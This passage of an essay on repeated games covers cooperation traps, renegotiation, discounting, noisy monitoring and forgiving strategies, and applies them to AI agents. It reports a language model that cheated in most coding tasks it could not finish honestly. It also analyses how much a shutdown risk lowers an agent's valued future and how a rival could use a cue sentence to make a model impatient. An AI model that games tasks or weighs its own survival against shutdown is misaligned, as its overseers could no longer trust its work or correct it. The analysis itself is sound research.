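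Their main existence result is less encouraging about escape, because the long-run pattern that patient partners sustain does not have to be good. They can sustain a pattern if there is an opening pair of actions at which each partner would get less than its long-run average, even by making its best reply.

Suppose two agents both attack in every other round and defect in the rest, for an average of about −3 each. When both attack, each gets −7, while an agent that did not attack would get −5. Suppose also that every new pair starts with one extra round of mutual attack, and that an agent that leaves or refuses to attack must go through that opening again with someone else. At a δ of 0.9, an agent does better to stay and keep attacking, and this remains true down to a δ of about 0.64.

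Being able to change partners protects an agent only if some other partner would treat it better. If the whole population follows the same destructive convention, a new partner will treat it just as badly. An agent that could withdraw and live alone would be better protected, because no equilibrium could give it less than it would get by itself.

### Whether talking is enough

Agents that take turns attacking each other would both gain by stopping, and they could enforce a truce with the penalties they already use. Suppose they agree to cooperate today and resume the attacks tomorrow, with the usual loss of turns for anyone who defects during the truce. Both prefer this to attacking today, and patient agents would keep to it. They can make the same agreement again tomorrow.

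Ray raises this kind of objection to weak renegotiation-proofness in general. If players believe in a set of possible futures, they can use those futures as promises and threats to support better behaviour today. Some of the original futures then look worse than what the players could have, so the players should no longer believe in them.

The same penalties can still prevent the truce if the agents expect to be punished under the old rule for agreeing to it. Farrell and Maskin assume that an old equilibrium no longer applies once all the players have agreed on a new one. They also describe two models that drop this assumption. In one, by Peter DeMarzo, any player can insist at any time on returning to the original rule. Patient players in a class of two-player games can once more sustain every payoff above the minmax level in that model.

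In Geir Asheim's model, such a rule can discourage agreement. Suppose the rule requires two players of the standard game to defect forever, and they agree to cooperate instead. One of them could defect, take 5, and then insist on the rule, which had required it to defect all along. The other would get 0 and have no grounds for complaint. A player that foresees this may turn down an offer that would benefit both of them.

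Proposing peace can also hurt the side that does it. In Slantchev's model, a side that makes a serious peace proposal ends up with a bad settlement. Renegotiation theory usually assumes that making a proposal does the proposer no harm and that a rejected proposal leaves expectations unchanged. If both assumptions hold for the agents, they could escape the war in Slantchev's model by agreeing to settle at once.

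The agents would still have to agree on terms. An attacker about to take its turn may demand more for stopping than a victim that has just been hit would. Miller and Watson model negotiation and disagreement explicitly, and find that how well the players can do depends critically on their relative bargaining power.

Frequent renegotiation can also produce repeated breakdowns. Ray describes a lender that deters default by threatening to make the borrower use a less profitable project. The threat is credible because the lender earns the same from either project. When more rounds remain, the threat supports larger loans, but once the loans become too large for the worse project, the threat disappears. In a game one round longer, the first loan falls back to the smallest size, and the cycle begins again. According to Farrell and Maskin, Bernheim and Ray found that in some versions of the repeated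 prisoner's dilemma, at intermediate levels of patience, only cyclic behaviour survives their own stronger test.

Communication would probably end a trap like the thermostat game, where all the agents have the same interest and just two can do better by acting together. It is less reliable when the first agent to stop can be punished under a rule. Agents could remain in that kind of conflict even if they all understood it and could discuss it, because each would need to believe that the old rule would no longer apply once they agreed to abandon it.

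## How patience changes what can be sustained

Greater patience makes both cooperation and traps easier to sustain. Grim trigger supports cooperation in the standard game once the discount factor δ reaches 0.5, while Taylor's rule holds a hundred thermostats at 99 degrees once δ reaches about 0.70. These thresholds come from different games, so they don't show that cooperation needs less patience in general. At a δ of 0.5, Taylor's rule can already hold the room at 98.6 degrees.

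Comparing good and bad outcomes within one game is fairer. The table uses the standard game with the attack action, in which mutual attack gives each agent −7 and an agent that is attacked but doesn't attack back gets −5.

| Pattern of play | Lowest δ | Average payoff of very patient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, with one round of mutual attack after a deviation | 0.20 | 3 |
| Mutual attack every second round, mutual defection in between | 0.33 | −3 |
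| Cooperation, with permanent mutual defection after a deviation | 0.50 | 3 |
| Mutual attack in two rounds out of three, then one of mutual defection | 0.77 | −4.3 |

In both attack patterns, an agent that fails to attack sends the pair back to the start of the cycle, so an agent that always refused would get −5 in every round. When the pair attacks every second round, the cycle is worth (−7 + δ)/(1 + δ) at its start, which is at least −5 if δ is at least one third.

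In this game, once two agents are patient enough to cooperate in every round, more patience cannot raise their equal payoffs above 3. It can still make more frequent attacks sustainable.

Each of these patterns remains an equilibrium at every δ above its threshold, but the full set of equilibrium payoffs need not grow as δ rises. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, cite Yamamoto's finding that without a shared random device, such as a public coin toss, the set can lose some payoffs as δ increases, even when δ is high.

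### Where an agent's discount factor comes from

Designers choose the discount factor for some AI agents. Reinforcement learning ordinarily trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, often with a discount on later ones. *MONA* (2025) proposes setting the discount factor to 0 so that agents do not learn to game their rewards over several steps. An agent that gave the future no weight would always defect in the standard game. But the reward in this method includes an overseer's approval, which can reflect long-term effects. An overseer who approved of cooperation for its later benefits could train an agent to cooperate, so the discount factor used in training does not by itself determine how patiently the agent behaves.

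Language models usually get their final training from judgments of single responses. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises this practice for ignoring consequences that are delayed or build up over many conversations. Such training gives a model little direct reason to value the future, though it may still have learned far-sighted reasoning from human writing.

How far ahead an agent plans also matters. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) points out that an agent may plan less far ahead than the person it works for would like, either by design or because longer planning takes too much computation. In one of its examples, an agent with a limited budget stopped taking a risky action when its planning horizon grew from 100 steps to 200.

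In a repeated game, a short horizon that moves forward can support cooperation better than a long one with a fixed end. Suppose an agent always counts the present round and the next two equally and ignores the rest. Against grim trigger in the standard game, it expects 9 from cooperating and 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 from defecting, so it cooperates. Two agents that both count 100 rounds up to a known last round would defect throughout, by backward induction from that round.

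An agent's effective discount factor is its own discount factor multiplied by the chance that the interaction continues at each step. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers an agent that earns a fixed reward at each step and that people might shut down. If the agent's own discount factor is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent a step, its future is worth about 50 steps of reward. Without that risk, it would be worth 100. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, removing the same risk raises the value only from 1.98 steps to 2. Indestructibility therefore matters much more to a patient agent than to a short-sighted one.

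The time between moves can matter more than any of these. If an agent discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, its δ is about 0.61 when it moves once a decade, 0.95 when it moves once a year and 0.9999 when it moves once a day. When it moves once a second, δ is within two billionths of 1. Agents that act at computer speed would pass every threshold in the table, although they may have less information about each other between decisions if they move faster.

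This calculation assumes that the agent discounts by calendar time. Reinforcement learning usually discounts by step, in which case δ depends on how many steps pass before the other agent can retaliate, not on speed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, δ is 0.99 if retaliation comes at the next step but only 0.37 if it takes 100 steps, which is too low for grim trigger to deter defection.

### What language models choose

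Researchers have tried to measure the patience of language models by offering them hypothetical money. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven recent models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Each model answered 30 times in each of five conditions. The answers yield a discount rate, k, where a reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k days. Without pressure, the models' median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006, so the most patient model halved a reward's value after about nine years and the least patient after five and a half months.

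These values were easy to shift. Telling a model in a new conversation that it was under pressure raised k by a factor of 2.8 on average, though k did not change for three of the seven models. When the same sentence followed a first round of answers, k rose by a factor of 12.6. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models were mostly responding to a cue in the conversation and that k does not measure a stable trait. They also found that stated choices do not always predict behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly.

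*EconEvals* (2025) found more consistent preferences. It asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of them. The interest rates that best fitted the answers ranged from 3.8 per cent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models tended to be more consistent. Giving the user different names hardly changed the results. But a model choosing for someone else may be giving sensible financial advice, which may not show how it would weigh its own payoffs.

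In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found values of k below 0.005 in small Qwen3 models, compared with about 0.013 in people. They also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account when choosing between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. One small model still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options, while several leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The researchers could also make the small model favour long-term or short-term answers by altering its internal activity, so a developer might be able to change an agent's patience after training.

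Some models may not have a discount rate to measure. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including some built for step-by-step reasoning, made choices that did not fit standard discounting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model said it had based its answer on typical human choices and had no preferences of its own.

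If the measured rates carried over to repeated games, impatience would rarely be the obstacle for fast-moving agents. Even if pressure multiplied the highest median k by 12.6, a reward one day away would keep about 93 per cent of its value. If rounds were a year apart, the choice of test would matter. The next round would keep 89 per cent of its value at the highest interest rate in *EconEvals* but only 31 per cent at the highest median k that Ozer and Nti found without pressure.

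### When one agent is more patient

The folk theorem usually assumes that all players have the same discount factor δ. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* that two players with different discount factors can both gain by trading payoffs over time, with the less patient player taking more at the start and the more patient one taking more later.

Suppose two players of the standard game have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. The impatient player exploits the patient one for the first ten rounds. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which the patient player exploits the impatient one. Any deviation leads to permanent mutual defection. At the start, the impatient player expects an average of about 3.8 and the patient one about 3.6, so both do better than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation. This would be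 impossible with equal discount factors, because their averages could not add up to more than 6. The plan is an equilibrium because each player always has more to lose from mutual defection than it could gain by deviating.

Some better plans are not sustainable. If the impatient player exploited the patient one for 20 rounds and the patient one then exploited the impatient one forever, they would average about 4.4 and 4.1. But from round 21, the impatient player would get 0 every round, and it could get 1 by defecting. Making the players more patient would not help, because the impatient player would still get 0 forever after the switch. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many such plans fail at any level of patience, even though each player's average payoff is good when measured from the start.

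Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that, if enforcement is ignored, suitable discount factors allow each player to get almost its highest possible payoff in the stage game, or nearly 5 each in the standard game. For sustainable plans, they construct strategies in which a player that deviates during the early, unequal phase is punished, and play then resumes from where it deviated.

People can find these trades when they are able to talk. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had 204 participants at Princeton play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a pair could coordinate on giving 6 to either player and 1 to the other, and both got nothing if they failed. The experimenters gave each player a separate chance of remaining active after each round. When these chances were 30 and 90 per cent, the less patient player, with the 30 per cent chance, got the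 6 for the first two or three rounds in nearly all games, and the more patient one got it from then on. Pairs with equal chances mostly took turns.

Even a small difference, between 30 and 40 per cent, helped pairs coordinate because it settled who should go first. But neither player could gain by breaking the arrangement in any single round, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether people would keep to a similar trade in a prisoner's dilemma.

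Patience also brings bargaining power. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum and get nothing until they agree. If the more patient side has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other has 0.9, the more patient side gets about 92 per cent if it proposes first and 91 per cent if the other side does. An agent therefore gains by seeming patient. If one sentence can make a language model much less patient, as in Ozer and Nti's tests, a rival might use such a sentence to get better terms.

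### Holding out for better terms

Even equally patient agents may disagree about how to share the gains from cooperation. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that must choose between two agreements before they can start cooperating. Each state prefers a different agreement, and both bear the costs of conflict until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either could break the agreement.

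A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce because cheating puts more future cooperation at risk. It also makes the better deal worth more, since the winner will enjoy it for longer. Suppose the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, and each state loses 5 a year by holding out. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the better deal is worth an extra 10 in total. A state will keep waiting only if the chance that its rival concedes makes up for the loss, which requires the rival to concede at a rate of 0.5 a year. In the equilibria with delay, each state concedes at that rate. If neither concedes at the very start, they expect to wait a year, and they have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within that time.

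The expected wait is two years at a discount rate of 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. Faster moves would not shorten the wait, because it depends on how the states discount calendar time.

The longer delays leave the states no worse off, because more patient states mind each year of delay less. At any of these discount rates, the standoff takes up about an eleventh of the future as the states weight it. But anyone else the conflict harms would suffer for more years.

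Fearon cites trade negotiations as evidence that deadlines matter. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired. Fearon's model also predicts faster agreement when the gains from cooperating are available only for a limited time. Indestructible agents in an endless game have no such deadline unless they set one.

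The model's most restrictive assumption is that only two agreements are possible. If agents can offer any compromise and know each other's preferences, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. Uncertainty about those preferences can still cause delay, because each side may hold out to show that it can withstand conflict. The argument is therefore a reason to expect harmful standoffs between patient agents sometimes, but not always.

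### When nobody knows δ exactly

The measured patience of language models varies widely, so AI agents may not know one another's discount factors (δ). Grim trigger still works because it is an equilibrium at every δ above its threshold. Theorists call an equilibrium with this property a Blackwell equilibrium, after a criterion David Blackwell introduced in 1962 for single-agent decisions. Taylor's rule is also a Blackwell equilibrium, so uncertainty about δ does not rule out the thermostat trap when the agents can observe everything.

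Requiring a strategy to remain an equilibrium over a range of discount factors rules out most deliberate randomising. A player will randomise between two actions only if it expects the same total discounted payoff from both. Suppose that, in the standard game, a player who defects gains 2 now and loses 2.5 in the next round. At a discount factor δ of 0.8, the later loss is worth 2 today, so the player is indifferent. At 0.81 it is worth 2.025, so the player strictly prefers to cooperate. Hörner and colleagues prove that no system of later rewards and punishments can balance such a difference over a range of discount factors, however narrow, so the two actions must bring the same payoff in the present round.

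The consequences depend on what the agents observe:

- **Perfect monitoring.** The folk theorem survives, but some punishments become milder because they required the punishers to randomise between actions with different immediate payoffs. In one example, the lowest payoff to which a player can be held rises from 0.5 to 0.75.
- **Public monitoring.** Without a shared random device, players in almost all games can randomise only when they are playing an equilibrium of the single-round game. This can make cooperation less profitable. In one prisoner's dilemma, very patient players can get about 1.04 each by occasionally defecting at random, which makes the other's defections easier to detect, but only 1 each if they cannot randomise.
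- **Private monitoring.** If the players' errors are independent and every signal is possible after any actions, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

To see why the last result holds, suppose the equilibrium requires both players to cooperate in the first round, but one sees a signal suggesting that the other defected. If that player trusts the equilibrium, it must conclude that the signal was an error. Because errors are independent, the signal also provides no information about what the other player saw or will do next. The player would therefore act on the signal only if it were indifferent between punishing and not punishing, and that indifference cannot hold over a range of discount factors. So signals trigger no punishment, and without punishment both players defect.

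The same theorem would rule out the thermostat trap if the dials had a finite number of settings and each prisoner saw only their own faulty thermometer, with independent errors that could produce any reading. The only Blackwell equilibrium outcome would then be for everyone to set their dial to 30.

Both conclusions depend on strict conditions. Hitoshi Matsushima proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals when players know δ. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that exact independence is a special case. The conclusions also assume that players make exact best replies. In the example above, a player that kept randomising at a δ of 0.81 would lose at most 0.025 in that decision, so agents that tolerate small losses might still cooperate.

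## How one misread action starts a feud

An agent that punishes defection will also punish cooperation that it mistakes for defection. Suppose two players of the standard game each misread the other's action 1 per cent of the time, and neither can tell when the other has misread. Such errors are certain in an endless game, so the outcome depends heavily on how the agents retaliate and how easily they stop.

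### One error under grim trigger and tit-for-tat

Two grim-trigger players cooperate until one of them misreads the other's action, and then both defect forever. If each has a 0.99 chance of reading the other correctly in a given round, the chance that both do is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so cooperation survives n rounds with probability 0.9801ⁿ. That is about one half after 35 rounds and 13 per cent after 100.

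Tit-for-tat players are less rigid, but they also get stuck. If A misreads B's cooperation as defection, A defects in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting, just as they would after a deliberate defection. They average 2.5 each per round until another error changes the pattern. If the victim of the latest defection misreads it as cooperation, both cooperate again. If the defector misreads the victim's cooperation as defection, both defect until another error makes them take turns again.

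All these changes are equally likely for each player, so in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

This result does not depend on the error rate, because rarer errors start fewer feuds but also end fewer. If players misread 1 per cent of actions, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and the feud that follows lasts about 150. If they misread only one action in 10,000, cooperation lasts about 5,000 rounds and the feud about 15,000. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low noise levels.

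A player that discounts the future cares less about a feud that starts late. The table gives the average discounted payoff at the start of the game when players misread 1 per cent of actions.

| δ | Two grim-trigger players | Two tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.72 | 2.91 |
| 0.99 | 1.68 | 2.53 |
| 0.999 | 1.10 | 2.29 |

Patience makes cooperation easier to enforce, but with these strategies it also lowers the players' expected payoffs, because patient players give more weight to what happens after the first error.

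Harsher retaliation makes errors more damaging. Suppose each agent cooperates unless it thinks the other has just used the attack action described earlier, in which case it attacks back. The pattern of feuds is the same, but the four outcomes are now worth 3, −1, −5 and −7 to a player. The long-run average is −2.5, which is worse than if both had always defected.

### Forgiving without inviting exploitation

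Molander's remedy is to cooperate some of the time regardless of what the other player did. A generous tit-for-tat player always answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives a defection with some probability q. If q is too large, the other player can take advantage of it.

Consider a very patient opponent that defects once and then cooperates again. It gains 2 at once. With probability 1 − q the generous player retaliates, and the opponent gets 0 in the next round instead of 3. The defection does not pay if

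3(1 − q) ≥ 2,

so q can be at most 1/3. An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the generous player forgives it and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4q. This stays below 3 as long as q is below 1/2, so the limit of 1/3 is the one that matters. Less patient opponents require more severity. The limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 0.26 at a δ of 0.9 and zero at two thirds.

Molander concluded that a player can be generous without risking exploitation, which is true in the sense that the opponent cannot do better than by cooperating. But if the opponent keeps defecting anyway, a player that forgives a third of the time averages only 0.67, less than the 1 it could secure by always defecting.

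Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this problem. A contrite player that defects by mistake keeps cooperating while the other player retaliates, so the exchange ends after one retaliation. It still retaliates against deliberate, unprovoked defection. However, contrition helps only if the player at fault knows it made a mistake. An agent that has misread an action believes its own retaliation was justified, so it does not act contritely, and two contrite players then feud exactly as two tit-for-tat players do.

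Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, is the perfect tit-for-tat mentioned earlier. It repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1, so a mistaken defection between two such players leads to only one round of mutual defection. A misreading has the same effect one round later. But against a constant defector, the strategy switches back to cooperation every second round, and the defector exploits it each time.

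The next table compares the remedies for very patient players. The first two columns of payoffs assume a 1 per cent error rate, and the last two assume no errors.

| Strategy | Both use it and misread actions | Both use it and carry out wrong actions | Against a constant defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 2.98 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
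| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |
| The same with two rounds of punishment | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0.67 | 2.33 |

In the standard game, ordinary win-stay, lose-shift punishes defection too little. A player facing it gets 3 by always defecting and 2.95 by using the same strategy. The version that punishes for two rounds deters defection when δ is at least about 0.62, but each error lowers payoffs slightly more than under the ordinary version.

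Researchers have disagreed about which remedy is best, partly because they tested the remedies against different opponents. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported that Pavlov did unexpectedly well in simulations of evolution in mixed populations. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, simulations and theory, with errors in carrying out actions. It found that Pavlov was not robust, that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even better against players that had.

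*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) helps to explain the difference. In its model, strategies with higher payoffs spread through a large population, and new ones occasionally appear by mutation. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. The possible strategies are tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift, constant cooperation and constant defection. Win-stay, lose-shift takes over if b is more than twice c, and constant defection takes over if b is less than that. More generally, win-stay, lose-shift takes over if the payoff from mutual cooperation is higher than the average of the payoffs from exploiting a cooperator and from mutual defection. In the standard game both values are 3, so the game is exactly on the boundary, and small errors are enough to tip it towards defection.

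Tit-for-tat never takes over in this model, partly because a population can become too forgiving as well as too vengeful. Among tit-for-tat players, those who always cooperate do at least as well as the rest, so their numbers can grow by chance until defectors find enough victims to spread.

Few simple strategies recover from errors. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) lists the 16 strategies that choose a definite action based only on the last round's outcome. As errors become rare, only three of them cooperate fully with copies of themselves, and only one of those, win-stay, lose-shift, can be a Nash equilibrium.

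Even win-stay, lose-shift depends on the players moving at the same time. If two players using it take turns and one defects by mistake, they fall into a cycle in which each cooperates on only one turn in three. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a strategy called Forgiver does better. It answers a defection with one defection, then tries to restore cooperation even if the other player has defected again. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that when players take turns, make errors and remember only the last round, stable cooperation requires them to forgive mutual defection at random, with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate. AI agents that run at different speeds would have to find such a rule without a common clock.

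### How people play when actions go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people deal with errors. The 384 participants, recruited at Harvard, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round and a new partner for each game. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. In most sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one, so they could not tell an accident from a deliberate defection.

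When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 per cent of the time. With the larger benefits they cooperated between 49 and 61 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied the error rate in the version with a benefit of 8:

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
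|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People became much more patient with defections when they knew that some were accidental. Many explained afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. At an error rate of 1/16, this patience kept cooperation as high as it was without errors, but at 1/8 cooperation fell.

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies people were using and simulated how each would do against the others. With errors and a benefit of 4 or more, most players used strategies that respond only after two or three defections, and these earned the most among the strategies people used. With a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, did best. It earned about 29.7 points per game, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat,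 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, which would have earned 25.4.

Tit-for-two-tats nearly eliminates accidental feuds. If players misread 1 per cent of moves, a player would misread cooperation as defection twice in a row only about once in 10,000 rounds, and even then its partner would ignore the single retaliation. But an opponent can defect every other round without provoking retaliation. In the standard game, that opponent would average 4 points per round and the tit-for-two-tats player 1.5.

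This weakness hardly mattered in the experiment. Some strategies that defected first and were lenient afterwards would have earned slightly more than the best cooperative ones (less than 1 per cent more when the benefit was 5 or 8), but people did not use them. A player that searched systematically for weaknesses would be more likely to find this one, and could also look for larger ones.

FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful replication of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. But the games lasted only about eight rounds on average, so they provide little evidence about feuds that might last for hundreds. Some players also remained pessimistic about cooperation. When the benefit was 8 and errors were common, about 23 per cent of players seemed to defect constantly, although this was the least profitable of the strategies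 in use. People who almost never cooperate have little chance to learn that cooperating would earn them more.

### When neither side knows what the other saw

So far, agents have retaliated by following a fixed rule, but an agent may also fight because it has come to distrust the other. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) shows how one misperception can create such distrust between two sides that would both prefer peace. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on whether each side knows what the other saw.

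In the model, a normal side prefers to be peaceful if the other side is peaceful and hostile if the other is hostile, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. There is also some chance that the other side is a "bad" type that is always hostile. The sides take turns moving first, and the side that moves second may mistake a peaceful action for a hostile one, but never the reverse. Seeing a peaceful action therefore proves that the other side is normal. Each side cares only about the current period, which removes the threats and rewards that the folk theorem relies on.

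Suppose, for example, that a normal side gets 1 from mutual peace, 0 from mutual hostility, −1 from being peaceful towards a hostile opponent, and 0.5 from attacking a peaceful one. Each side initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is bad, and a side mistakes 1 per cent of peaceful actions for hostile ones. A normal side that moves first will try peace only if it thinks the chance of facing a bad opponent is below about 49 per cent.

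Suppose A starts peacefully, but B sees a hostile action. By Bayes' rule, B's estimate that A is bad jumps from 5 to 84 per cent:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84.

B therefore responds with hostility, and is hostile again when it moves first in the next period.

**If the misperception is public,** A knows what B saw and that a normal B would now be hostile, so A learns nothing new from B's hostility. A stays peaceful the next time it moves first, B almost certainly sees this correctly, and peace follows. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal sides always reach lasting peace in this version, even after a long run of errors.

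If the misperception is private, A knows only that B appeared hostile. B might be bad, B might have misread A's first action, or A might be misreading B now. A's estimate of the probability that B is bad rises to 73 per cent, so A becomes hostile in the third period. This confirms B's suspicion, and the two normal sides fight forever. B makes the same error in both versions, but here it leads to a feud because A cannot tell that B's hostility is a response to that error.

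The result changes again in a third version with shorter memory, where each side, when moving first, knows only what it saw of the other's most recent opening move, as if each generation inherited a conflict without knowing how it began. Early on, a conflict is strong evidence of a bad opponent because there has been little time for an accident to start one. After enough periods, an accident becomes so plausible that the conflict is only weak evidence, and a normal side tries peace again.

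In the example, the sides try peace every 6 periods. If misperceptions become ten times rarer, an apparent act of hostility is more convincing, and the sides try peace only every 55 periods. Conflicts start less often but last much longer, so the share of periods in which the second side responds with hostility falls only from about 3.4 to 2.8 per cent. It levels off at about 2.7 per cent however rare errors become. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that reducing misperceptions alone does much less for peace than reducing both misperceptions and mistrust.

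One cited example of such cycles is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeatedly from 1851 onwards. After a Liberal leader was murdered in 1948, the Conservatives took the agitation of street mobs as a move against them, and the violence escalated into a long civil war. Hard-line leaders negotiated a power-sharing agreement in 1957, though neither side had softened.

The permanent trap depends on assuming that neither side cares about the future. Suppose that, in the private version, A considers making one peaceful gesture. A sees a 27 per cent chance that B is normal, so the gesture lowers A's expected payoff in that period by about 0.46. But if B is normal and sees the gesture correctly, A can expect peace worth 1 in every later period. On these numbers, the gesture is worthwhile if A's δ is above about 0.63. Acemoglu and Wolitzky likewise suggest that forward-looking leaders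 could break a trap, or that leaders could choose gestures that are hard to misread, as Nelson Mandela did when he wore the South African team's jersey at the 1995 Rugby World Cup.

### How a feud can end when nobody can be removed

Indestructibility makes peaceful gestures safer, because an agent that makes one risks a loss but not its own destruction. In the example, a side that is peaceful towards a hostile opponent loses 1, and it will try peace until it thinks the chance of facing a bad opponent is 49 per cent. If the loss rose to 9, it would stop trying at 9 per cent.

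When agents cannot be eliminated, a feud has one less way to end. Suppose that after each round there is a 1 per cent chance that one of two tit-for-tat players is replaced by a newcomer and the pair starts again with cooperation. If 1 per cent of moves are misread, such pairs have a long-run average payoff of about 2.53 per round. Two players that can never be replaced average 2.25, because their feuds continue until something else ends them.

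A second misreading can, by luck, end a feud between tit-for-tat players, but it is just as likely to turn alternating retaliation into mutual defection. It cannot help grim-trigger players, because nothing they see will make them cooperate again. Forgiveness ends feuds more reliably, but an agent has to adopt a forgiving strategy before it knows whether its opponent will exploit its forgiveness. Randomised forgiveness can also be hard to defend to the people an agent acts for. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that random rules are unpopular in public policy.

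The agents can also agree to end the feud, subject to the problems of renegotiation described earlier. They might also agree in advance on regular amnesties. If two tit-for-tat players erased the record every 20 rounds and started again with cooperation, they would average about 2.91 per round if 1 per cent of actions were misread. But a fixed date gives each stretch of 20 rounds a known last round, in which defection goes unpunished, so the backward reasoning that defeats cooperation in finite games applies to every stretch.

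Random amnesty dates avoid this. Suppose a draw that both players see declares an amnesty after 5 per cent of rounds. A player that defects still faces retaliation 95 per cent of the time, and the pair averages about 2.83. Both agents have to see every draw, because an amnesty that only one of them knew about would cause another misunderstanding.

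## How well agents must observe one another

Forgiving strategies recover much of the payoff that agents would otherwise lose by misreading one another's actions, but noisy signals can also cause losses that no strategy can avoid. The size of these losses depends on how much the signals reveal about the agents' actions and whether they show who defected.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled firms that have agreed to restrict output but, as in the earlier example of public monitoring, see only a noisy market price. In their equilibrium, whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms produce more for a fixed number of periods, which lowers everyone's profits. No firm cheats, so every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price. They still raise output, because each firm would cheat if low prices had no consequences.

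This is chronic punishment, but here it is the price of cooperation. To see how high the price can be, suppose two players of the standard game see a public signal that is bad with probability q if both cooperate and r if one defects. After a bad signal, each suffers a future loss worth L today. Defecting gains 2 and raises the chance of that loss by r − q, so L must be at least 2/(r − q). But bad signals also follow honest cooperation with probability q, so the players pay an average of

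2q/(r − q)

in every round. If q is 10 per cent and r is 50 per cent, the cost is 0.5 and cooperation is worth 2.5 instead of 3. If r is only 20 per cent, the cost is 2, which leaves each player with 1, no better than endless defection. The discount factor δ does not appear in the formula. Patience makes a large enough threat possible, but bad signals come just as often.

In a similar example from Hörner and colleagues, the good signal is 90 per cent likely if both players cooperate, 80 per cent if one does and 10 per cent if neither does. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Players who do not randomise can get at most 1 each, half of what full cooperation would give them, however patient they are. The small improvement mentioned earlier comes from each player defecting at random in about one round in twenty,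 which works because a bad signal is very likely when both defect.

### Telling who defected

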